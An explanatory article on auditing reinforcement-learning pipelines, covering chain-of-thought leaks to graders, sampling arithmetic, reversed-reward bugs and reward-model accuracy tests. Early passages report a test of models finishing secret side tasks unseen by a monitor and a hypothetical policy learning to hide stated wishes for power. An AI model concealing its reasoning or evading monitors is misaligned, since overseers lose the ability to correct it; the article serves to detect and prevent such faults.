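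More leaks turned up later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August estimates of the share of leaked episodes: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also wrote that it had believed almost all the sources were gone, but then discovered others. Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, notes that the 2.7% is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

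The leaks' effect on the models is hard to tell, because Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors and may be better at keeping secrets for that reason alone. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model completes a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic called it plausible that the leak had somewhat affected such abilities. By August, as thezvi reads the later report, the company believed the leak had substantially damaged its ability to monitor that model's reasoning.

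In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts. OpenAI found the problem by building an automated system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs.

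### How many inputs to read

Whether reading samples would have caught these leaks depends mainly on how common they were. If a fault affects a share *p* of the inputs, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 samples and a fault in 8% of inputs, that is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For rare faults, this is close to 3/*p*.

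| Share affected | Where this rate comes from | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 0.02% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 0.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 76% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 90% | about 3,000 |
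| 0.01% | Upper limit for the early Opus 4.6 error | 99% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research judged that reading the exact reward input of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% leak, but that the earlier leak would have been much harder to spot. At two minutes per transcript, reading 100 samples takes a little over three hours, and reading 30,000 takes a thousand hours.

The arithmetic assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. Redwood limits its claim to readers who have been told that the chain of thought should not be there. If the reader notices only half of the leaks, a fault in 8% of samples is as easy to miss as one in 4%, and the chance of missing it in 100 samples rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, which is still small. A reader who doesn't know the rule will miss the fault however many samples there are.

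Random sampling is also inefficient when faults cluster, as they usually do. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, with nobody responsible for checking them all. If a fault affects every episode in one environment, reading one episode from each environment will find it, even if that environment supplies only 0.01% of the training data. With 500 environments, that means reading 500 transcripts instead of 30,000. For the same reason, the developer in the running example should read a few pairs from each data source. A hundred random pairs would probably include some from the safety source, which supplied 5,000 pairs (the chance of getting none is 0.6%), but would almost certainly include none if that source had supplied only 50.

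One sample per environment can still miss a fault that appears only in some episodes, such as very long ones or ones where a tool fails. Redwood adds that before a first production run, a developer may not yet have a representative sample of environments. It also suggests auditing the most influential parts of training more closely, which may include the end of a run.

Software can search every input instead of a sample, as OpenAI's scan of past runs did. This removes the sampling problem for any fault that someone has thought to search for. Redwood estimates that noticing the leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch such environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

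### A leak too weak to measure

A developer who finds a leak can then check whether it changed any scores. OpenAI compared its grader's scores with and without access to the chain of thought and found no easily measured effect. A separate measure of how well the models' reasoning can be monitored also stayed fairly constant through the affected training stages.

In its review, Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence that the leak did little, but objects that the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If the two graders that didn't see the reasoning disagree on, say, 3% of transcripts, a leak that changes 1% of scores would not show up.

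Even a 1% effect can matter in a large training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those cases, then the policy's reasoning influenced its reward on 1.5 billion tokens.

The effect could also fall entirely on the transcripts that matter most. Redwood imagines a policy that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and a grader that marks down only those. That is 1.5% × 0.1% of all transcripts, or 15 in a million. By the rule of 3 divided by *p*, someone reading at random would need about 200,000 transcripts for a good chance of seeing one. Yet the policy might learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

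How much a weak signal matters depends partly on the training algorithm. Redwood assumes that the effect is proportional, so a signal with a ten-thousandth of the reward's variation has the same effect as full-strength training on a ten-thousandth of the transcripts. GRPO can break this proportion because it divides by the spread of scores within each group of replies. Suppose four replies are equally good and would all score 7, but the reasoning behind one of them earns it an extra 0.1. The standard deviation is then 0.043, and the favoured reply gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 10 and the others 7. Random noise is amplified in the same way, but it tends to average out because it favours different replies each time, while a consistent preference for one kind of reasoning does not average out.

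But when OpenAI deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments, the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that a rare admission of bad intentions may disappear at a different rate from, for example, a tone of doubt. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the leak had added, and estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something alarming. It also warns against focusing only on leaks, because rewarding a model's visible answers can change its hidden reasoning too.

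Redwood would also have liked to see the average difference between the scores that graders give with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would estimate how much of the reward depended on the leaked text, whereas a count of agreements measures only how often two graders match. A developer who hasn't started training can more simply remove the reasoning from the grader's input and use the nonsense-word test to confirm that it is gone.

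## Do sign and ordering tests catch a reversed reward?

A misplaced minus sign can reverse the reward even when the scorer receives the right text. To check for this, a developer scores *known pairs*, pairs of replies whose right order nobody would dispute, and checks that the better reply scores higher. This catches a reversal inside the reward model but can miss one later in the code, which is probably where OpenAI's 2019 bug was.

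### The 2019 sign flip

Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2 to continue book passages cheerfully. Labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative even if its tone was positive. A code refactor then accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

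The paper suggests a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong. This only helps if labellers see what the policy is currently writing. They did in the project's online runs, where labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy produced a sample, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, the paper explains, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The paper doesn't print the faulty formula. The following is a reconstruction from its wording, which fits if "the reward" means the whole quantity that training maximises, penalty included:

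| Version of the code | What training maximises | What the policy learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | r − β KL | Good, fluent text |
| Whole reward negated | −r + β KL | Gibberish |
| Whole reward negated, KL term reversed as well | −r − β KL | Bad, fluent text |

The middle version produces gibberish because it rewards the policy for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy always writes a random string that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts. The KL term alone then gives the policy 0.5 × ln(10¹²), or about 13.8. If r only ranges from −1 to 1, sensible text can't score as high.

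In the last version the penalty works normally and only r has the wrong sign. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a good reply with r = +1 and a bad one with r = −1. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy gives the good reply a share of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} = 98\% \quad \text{(intended)}, \qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{2}} = 2\% \quad \text{(both signs reversed)}$$

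The KL from the starting model is 0.60 in both cases, so a developer monitoring it would not notice the fault. The reward curve might not reveal it either. In the faulty run, the average of r falls from 0 to −0.96, but the quantity the code maximises rises, so a developer who plots that quantity would think the run was successful.

### Testing the whole path

In this reconstruction, the reward model works correctly. It scores cheerful text above explicit text and would pass any test on known pairs. To catch the bug, a test has to cover the whole path from the reward model to the policy.

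An end-to-end sign test checks for a reversed reward. The developer takes a disposable copy of the starting model and a pair of replies, one known to be better, and records the log-probability that the copy gives each reply. The training code then processes both replies as if the policy had just written them, and makes a single update. Afterwards, the better reply should have become more likely relative to the worse one.

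If the two replies are the only options and the better one has probability p, the update changes its log-odds in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}})$$

where R is the reward as the training code computes it. The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so only the sign of the difference in rewards matters. With p = 0.5 and rewards of +1 and −1, the expression equals 0.5 in correct code and −0.5 in the 2019 code. Real replies share words and the network shares weights, so one update can make both replies more likely or both less likely. That is why the test should compare the two log-probabilities instead of looking at the better reply alone. There is also a practical trap: many training schedules begin with a learning rate of zero, in which case the first update changes nothing and the test needs a small fixed rate.

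The sign test doesn't check the sign of the KL penalty, because the policy and the starting model are identical before the first update and the penalty is zero either way. A separate drift test does check it. The developer trains a copy of the starting model for a few steps to make one reply more likely, then sets the reward r to zero and runs one update with the penalty on. If the sign is correct, the copy's probabilities should move back towards the starting model's.

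| What the code maximises | Sign test | Drift test |
|---|---|---|
| r − β KL (intended) | Pass | Pass |
| −r + β KL | Fail | Fail |
| −r − β KL (the 2019 bug) | Fail | Pass |
| r + β KL | Pass | Fail |

Both tests take minutes. Since a refactor caused the 2019 bug, they belong with the tests that run after every change to the code.

### Building known pairs

Ordinary preference pairs are too uncertain to test whether a reward is reversed. When members of the 2019 team independently picked the best of four continuations, two of them agreed only 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, also collected comparisons on which several trusted labellers agreed and used them to screen out careless freelancers. More reliable comparisons like these can also test a reward model.

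Otherwise a developer can write the pairs, usually a helpful answer against gibberish, a correct answer against a wrong one, and a safe reply against a harmful one. The gibberish pairs are the easiest to write and the least informative, since a reward model can pass them on fluency alone. In the running example, the reward model would probably still score a polite refusal above random letters, even though the swapped safety labels trained it to prefer dangerous instructions to refusals. Each data source therefore needs pairs whose responses differ in the property its labels record.

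The two replies in a correct-against-wrong pair should match except for the error. A good way to write such a pair is to copy a correct solution and change one step and the final number. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that the mathematics pairs of RewardBench also differed in format. Every chosen reply put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original score had come from recognising the box.

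Not many pairs are necessary. Suppose a sound reward model gets 90% of easy pairs right, so that a fully reversed one gets 10%:

| Pairs per source | Pass mark | Sound model passes | Model that guesses passes | Reversed model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 98.7% | 17% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 15 | 98.9% | 2% | almost never |

Ten pairs per source are enough to detect a complete reversal. Twenty are enough to also detect a reward model that learned nothing from a source, as happens when half the labels are swapped. These counts apply only if the pairs are independent. Twenty versions of the same refusal provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one pair than of twenty.

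The developer should log the margins as well as the number of correct pairs. Swapping a quarter of a source's labels roughly halves the margins but can leave every known pair in the right order. Since the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, the developer has to divide the margins by the scores' standard deviation before comparing them with an earlier version's.

The developer also needs to report results separately for each source. Suppose the average margin in the running example is +2 on the sound sources and −2 on safety. If the developer picks known pairs in proportion to the training data, the reward model orders about 95% of them correctly and the average margin is 1.8, so both figures look healthy. With twenty pairs per source, the model orders almost none of the safety pairs correctly, which makes the problem obvious. The end-to-end test needs a pair from each source for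 the same reason.

### When accuracy is close to one half

A reversed reward model should agree with far fewer than 50% of preference labels. Interconnects' batch-size investigation tested a cost model, which gives higher scores to worse replies, and found that it agreed with 45% to 46% of the labels. According to its model card, a related model, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, is meant to make a chatbot safer and more harmless, whereas the test labels came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and mostly concern helpfulness.

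Negating the scores to correct for the reversed convention would raise agreement with the labels only to about 55%. The chosen replies averaged 3.61 and the rejected ones 3.77, a difference of 0.16 on scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5. With its scores simply negated, the strong reward model in the same investigation would have agreed with about 24% of the labels, with a margin of −2.64.

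With 985 prompts, chance alone moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points either way, so 45% is probably a real lean in the wrong direction. The lean is very weak, most likely because the model measures harm and few of the pairs differ in harm. A developer can determine the sign by scoring twenty pairs of the kind the model was built for. A cost model should give the harmful reply the higher number in nearly all of them. The pipeline must then negate the score exactly once. If a wrapper already negates it, a second minus sign would reverse the reward again.

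Ziegler and colleagues print the reward model's loss as the average log-probability of the labellers' choices, without the minus sign that Lambert includes. Minimising the formula as printed would produce a reward model that favours the rejected replies. This error is easy to see in the loss curve. The correct loss on pairs starts near 0.69, when all margins are close to zero, and can never go below 0. Without the minus sign, it starts near −0.69 and keeps falling. Swapped labels are harder to spot because they leave the loss curve looking normal.

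Accuracy can also fall below 50% when every sign is correct. Wu and colleagues changed the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not have changed which response was better, and in many cases accuracy dropped below chance. Some of the changes were plainly adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the wrong one.

### Rewording and swapping the prompt

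Scoring each known pair under several wordings helps distinguish a reversal from this kind of fragility. A reversed reward gets the order wrong in every wording, while a fragile one gets it wrong in only some.

Small changes in wording can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. *reWordBench* applies 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks. For a reward model with standard training, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about five points on each, so most of the drop came from more unusual changes. Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the drop on chat, but accuracy on the original wording fell by three points.

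Prompted graders can be much less steady than reward models. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each call for one of four replies in different styles, and gave every prompt three wordings:

| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | Same ranking of all four replies in all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward model (8 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
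| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 10.1% |

Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, and the paper gives no human score, so it is hard to say how far 70% is from the best achievable score. The last column is easier to interpret. Two of these scorers are almost equally accurate, but one changes its ranking far more often when only the wording changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found something similar in graders that judge robots' behaviour. Some general-purpose models switched between "failure" and "success" on more than half of the recordings when the instruction described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. Models trained specifically to give rewards were more consistent.

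These figures are compatible with a more reassuring result. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the stability of seven reward models across three paraphrases and found values between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 means no change. The best reward model in *RMGAP* was among them, at 0.97. At that stability, paraphrasing accounts for 3% of the variance in scores, a typical shift of √0.03, or 0.17 standard deviations. A shift of that size can easily reorder four competent replies that differ in style, but it can't put gibberish above a good answer. A known pair with a wide margin should therefore keep its order when reworded, and a developer should investigate if it doesn't.

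A different test swaps the prompt to check whether the score depends on the question at all. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired similar questions that have different answers, such as what "RAM" and "ROM" stand for. Their reward models scored the right answer above the other question's answer 53.6% of the time, and scored an answer higher under the right question 49.4% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and people managed about 82% on both tasks.

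The 49.4% is less damning than it looks. It compares scores across two prompts, and Bradley-Terry fitting leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary. A developer can avoid the problem by combining all four scores. With questions A and B and their right answers a and b, the quantity

$$[\,r(A,a) - r(A,b)\,] + [\,r(B,b) - r(B,a)\,]$$

should be positive, and any amount added to every score under one question cancels out. The 53.6% has no such excuse, because it compares two answers to the same question.

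Newer reward models do well on an easier version of the test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each reply under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. The reply's own prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of replies, compared with 20% expected by chance. When they replaced the replies with one stock sentence, the result fell to chance, so the zero points don't explain the models' success. Prompts for related tasks were harder to tell apart. For one model, the average penalty for a wrong prompt shrank from 3.6 to 1.9 standard deviations.

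Format faults also affect this test. In four of the five main models that use an end marker, removing the marker cut the penalty for a random wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. A developer who sees that penalty shrink after changing the template has good reason to print the inputs again.

### What easy pairs cannot reveal

Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a reward model can rank replies of similar quality. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on its easier predecessor, RewardBench. The policy's replies to a prompt will mostly be similar in quality, since they all come from the same model.

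Tests on known pairs also miss any change that raises or lowers all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. Such a change is usually harmless when training compares replies to the same prompt, but many developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping the highest-scored replies across a whole dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of six reward models, then kept the top 30% of all replies. The subtraction didn't change the order of replies within any prompt, so any test on known pairs would have given the same results before and after. But the average helpfulness of the selected replies fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

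A reward with the correct sign can still have the wrong target. In the same 2019 project, the summarisation policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. That reward would probably have scored an accurate summary above an inaccurate one, and both above gibberish. A known pair would have revealed the problem only if someone had thought to compare a copied summary with an equally accurate one in new words.

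## What does held-out preference accuracy show, and what does it miss?

Known pairs are easy by design, so a reward model can pass them and still rank ordinary replies poorly. Held-out accuracy tests it on ordinary pairs. The developer sets aside some preference pairs, trains the reward model on the rest, and measures how often it scores the chosen reply higher in the held-out pairs. Most papers on reward models report this number, and it takes little extra work to compute from any preference dataset.

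The result is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of pairs. If the true accuracy is a and the n test pairs are independent, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a reward model is right 75% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.1 percentage points with 50 pairs, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a test on 1,000 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 72% and 78%.

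The formula understates the uncertainty when several pairs share a prompt. With up to 36 pairs per prompt, as in InstructGPT's data, 1,000 pairs could come from only 28 prompts. It is safer to compute accuracy for each prompt and then take the standard error across prompts. The formula also leaves out noise from the software. Changing the batch size alone can move accuracy by about a point.

### Why a perfect model scores below 100%

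A reward model can't predict a labeller's lapses. Take the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers, and suppose every pair has a favourite that each labeller picks with probability p. Two labellers agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other reply, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad p = 0.84$$

A perfect reward model, which always gives the favourite the higher score, would match 84% of the labels.

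If two labellers agree 73% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, a perfect model matches about 84% of the labels. If instead 46% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and labellers choose at random on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model matches only 73% of the labels. In general, if two labellers agree on a share A of the pairs, the ceiling on accuracy lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. A score of 75% on data with 73% agreement could therefore be as good as possible or nine points below the ceiling.

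More careful labelling raises the ceiling on held-out accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that cleaned up 40 million public preference pairs. For the most reliable part of the data, annotators could check facts with search engines and language models. When people without those tools relabelled the same pairs, they matched the earlier labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Language models given human guidance and similar human-labelled examples matched them on 93% and 84%. A developer who has a second group relabel a couple of hundred test pairs can estimate A, and from it the range in which a good score should fall.

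### The swapped 5% again

In the running example, the loader swaps the labels on the safety source, which makes up 5% of the data. Assume that a sound reward model would score 75% on every source, and that the faulty one learns the safety pairs exactly in reverse, so that it scores 25% there. Its overall accuracy on correctly labelled pairs is

$$0.95 \times 75\% + 0.05 \times 25\% = 72.5\%$$

| Test set | Sound model | Faulty model | Gap in standard errors |
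|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from all sources, correct labels | 75% | 72.5% | 1.8 |
| 50 safety pairs, correct labels | 75% | 25% | 8.2 |
| 1,000 pairs from all sources, labels from each model's own loader | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50 safety pairs, labels from each model's own loader | 75% | 75% | 0 |

A developer who sees 72.5% would probably attribute it to chance, especially since nobody knows in advance that the accuracy should be 75%. It would take 2,700 correctly labelled pairs for the gap to reach three standard errors. Fifty pairs from the affected source give much stronger evidence, and the 1,000-pair test set already contains about that many, so the developer only has to report accuracy by source.

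Splitting the results by source creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 sources of 50 pairs each, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one source with no problems will score two or more standard errors below its true accuracy. Three standard errors is a better threshold, and a reversal still exceeds it easily.

The bottom half of the table is the larger problem, because no breakdown helps if the same faulty loader processed both the training and test labels. One solution is to label some pairs afresh and pass them to the reward model directly. Liu and colleagues' annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, so fifty pairs would cost at most $35 and take up to about four hours.

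Using a reward model that somebody else trained can be even easier. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used a public Skywork model to score the chosen and rejected replies in each of its candidate datasets, and reports the average scores by dataset. In the running example, an outside model that is right 75% of the time would agree with only 25% of the safety labels that the faulty loader swapped. The developer's own reward model can't reveal the swap this way, because it learned from the same labels.

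Disagreement with an outside model is a reason to read some pairs, but it doesn't prove there is a bug. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each of about 40 public datasets and tested them all on the same benchmarks. The model fitted to a harmlessness dataset agreed with only 41.9% of the labels on a general human-preference benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. The dataset's labels might have been reversed, or its labellers might have preferred refusals that ordinary users dislike. Reading twenty pairs would probably show which. A model fitted to all the datasets together scored 65.5% on that benchmark, so the pooled score didn't reveal the disagreement.

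Wrong labels are common enough in public data to make checking them worthwhile. Liu and colleagues built a filter that compared existing labels with the rankings from two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs. In a random sample of the pairs whose labels the filter reversed, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Developers often want to know whether a new reward model is worse than the last one. If they test each on its own 1,000 pairs, the errors of both results add up, and a gap of 2.5 points is only 1.3 standard errors. Testing both on the same pairs removes much of that noise, since every pair that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancels out. If b is the number of pairs that only the old model gets right and c the number that only the new one gets right, then

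$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose the old model is sound, the new one was trained on the swapped safety labels, and they disagree only on the 50 safety pairs in the test set. The old model is right on about 37.5 of those pairs and the new one on about 12.5. The difference in accuracy is still 2.5 points, but its standard error is only 0.7 points. The difference is therefore about 3.5 standard errors, compared with 1.8 before on the same 1,000 pairs.

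Real models never match that closely. If the two also disagree on 95 of the other 950 pairs, which could easily happen with two separately trained models, the gap shrinks to about two standard errors. The list of disputed pairs is then more useful than the statistic, because anyone reading it would notice that a third of the pairs are about safety, although safety pairs are only a twentieth of the data. This check works only if the labels are correct and the old model wasn't trained on data from the same faulty loader.

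### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Even a precise, correctly labelled accuracy figure is useful only if reward models with higher scores produce better policies. The best-known test of this comes from *RewardBench 2*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A model that scores the right reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, scores it above all three only 73% of the time.

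The team tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling, which means drawing 16 replies from a fixed model and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The replies answered questions from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results was 0.87. The team picked a fairly weak model to write the replies, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice between them made little difference. With a strong model writing the replies, the correlation might be weaker.

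The results were less clear for reinforcement learning. The team used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, fitted to prompts like those in training | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
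| Two built on Tulu, fitted to other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, fitted to flipped labels | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |

In the top row, accuracy varies by 19 points, but the trained policies' scores vary by barely one. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The Llama-based models have the highest accuracy and the best best-of-16 results, yet the most accurate of them improved the policy by just 0.4 points. Both families descend from the same base model, so a different starting point a few training stages back was enough to keep higher accuracy from producing a much better policy. A smaller KL penalty did not close the gap.

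A single correlation coefficient would hide this pattern. Across all 17 reward models, the figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmark score and policy performance. Without the three that learned from flipped labels, it is about −0.7. Accuracy identified the broken reward models, but among the others, higher accuracy tended to go with worse policies, mainly because the most accurate ones came from the wrong model family.

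### Order and distance

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what follows from that difference. They define accuracy as the chance that a reward model puts a random pair of replies in the same order as the true reward. This leaves open where the pairs come from, and the choice turns out to matter. To measure the distances, they use *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the replies that the policy writes to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such replies:

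$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster at first. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling and a bad reply. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.2. A ranks every pair correctly, while B reverses the middling and bad replies, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest kind of policy training, the push on each reply is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the good reply, that is 1/3 × 0.01 with A and 1/3 × 0.6 with B, so the initial push is 60 times larger with B.

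If the only problem with A's scores were their small scale, multiplying them by 50 would fix it, and GRPO would fix it automatically by dividing by the spread of each group. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a model gives clearly different scores to replies in general, but not to the ones this policy tends to write.

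Their first theorem puts a floor under the training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the starting policy. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

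A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and another that gets nearly every pair wrong but improves the policy quickly. The inaccurate one works because it scores a single excellent reply far above all the others, even though it misorders the rest. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply, and it shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones tend to be slow. A third result is that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. In best-of-N, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which is consistent with the high correlation in *RewardBench 2*.

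To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with reward models that they had fitted to different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs came from the policy itself and others from the UltraFeedback dataset. A strong public reward model played the part of the true reward. They also took that true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. Four of the reward models show the pattern:

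| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted half to each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

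The negative figures are largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow, and they acknowledge that the sign can change with the choice of reward models. Accuracy on the policy's own replies ranks the five ordinary models in exactly the same order as reward variance, while accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks them in nearly the opposite order. For a developer, a few hundred freshly labelled pairs of replies from the starting policy would be a much better guide than a public benchmark, and the scores on those replies also give the reward variance.

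### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on the policy. If a bad reply's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training makes that reply less likely anyway. An error on a reply that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least for a while. The proof of this requires the reply to be rarer for longer training runs, so it doesn't rule out a rare exploit that takes over late in a long run.

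Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best possible reply is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes up each reply in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best reply and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Because the push on the mediocre reply is 26 times as strong, it can crowd out the best one for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre reply −1 would be less accurate, but the policy would move straight towards the best reply.

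Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the measure so that a wrong ordering doesn't count as an error if the rejected reply still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. As in the earlier study, the true reward came from another reward model instead of human judgement, so these results show how well one model's scores predict another's.

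Graders can also pick the right reply for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. They used each to train a copy of the same policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. Both graders explain their verdicts, so the team could check the explanations against reference ones. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a grader might praise a reply's bullet points when the reply was better because it was kinder.

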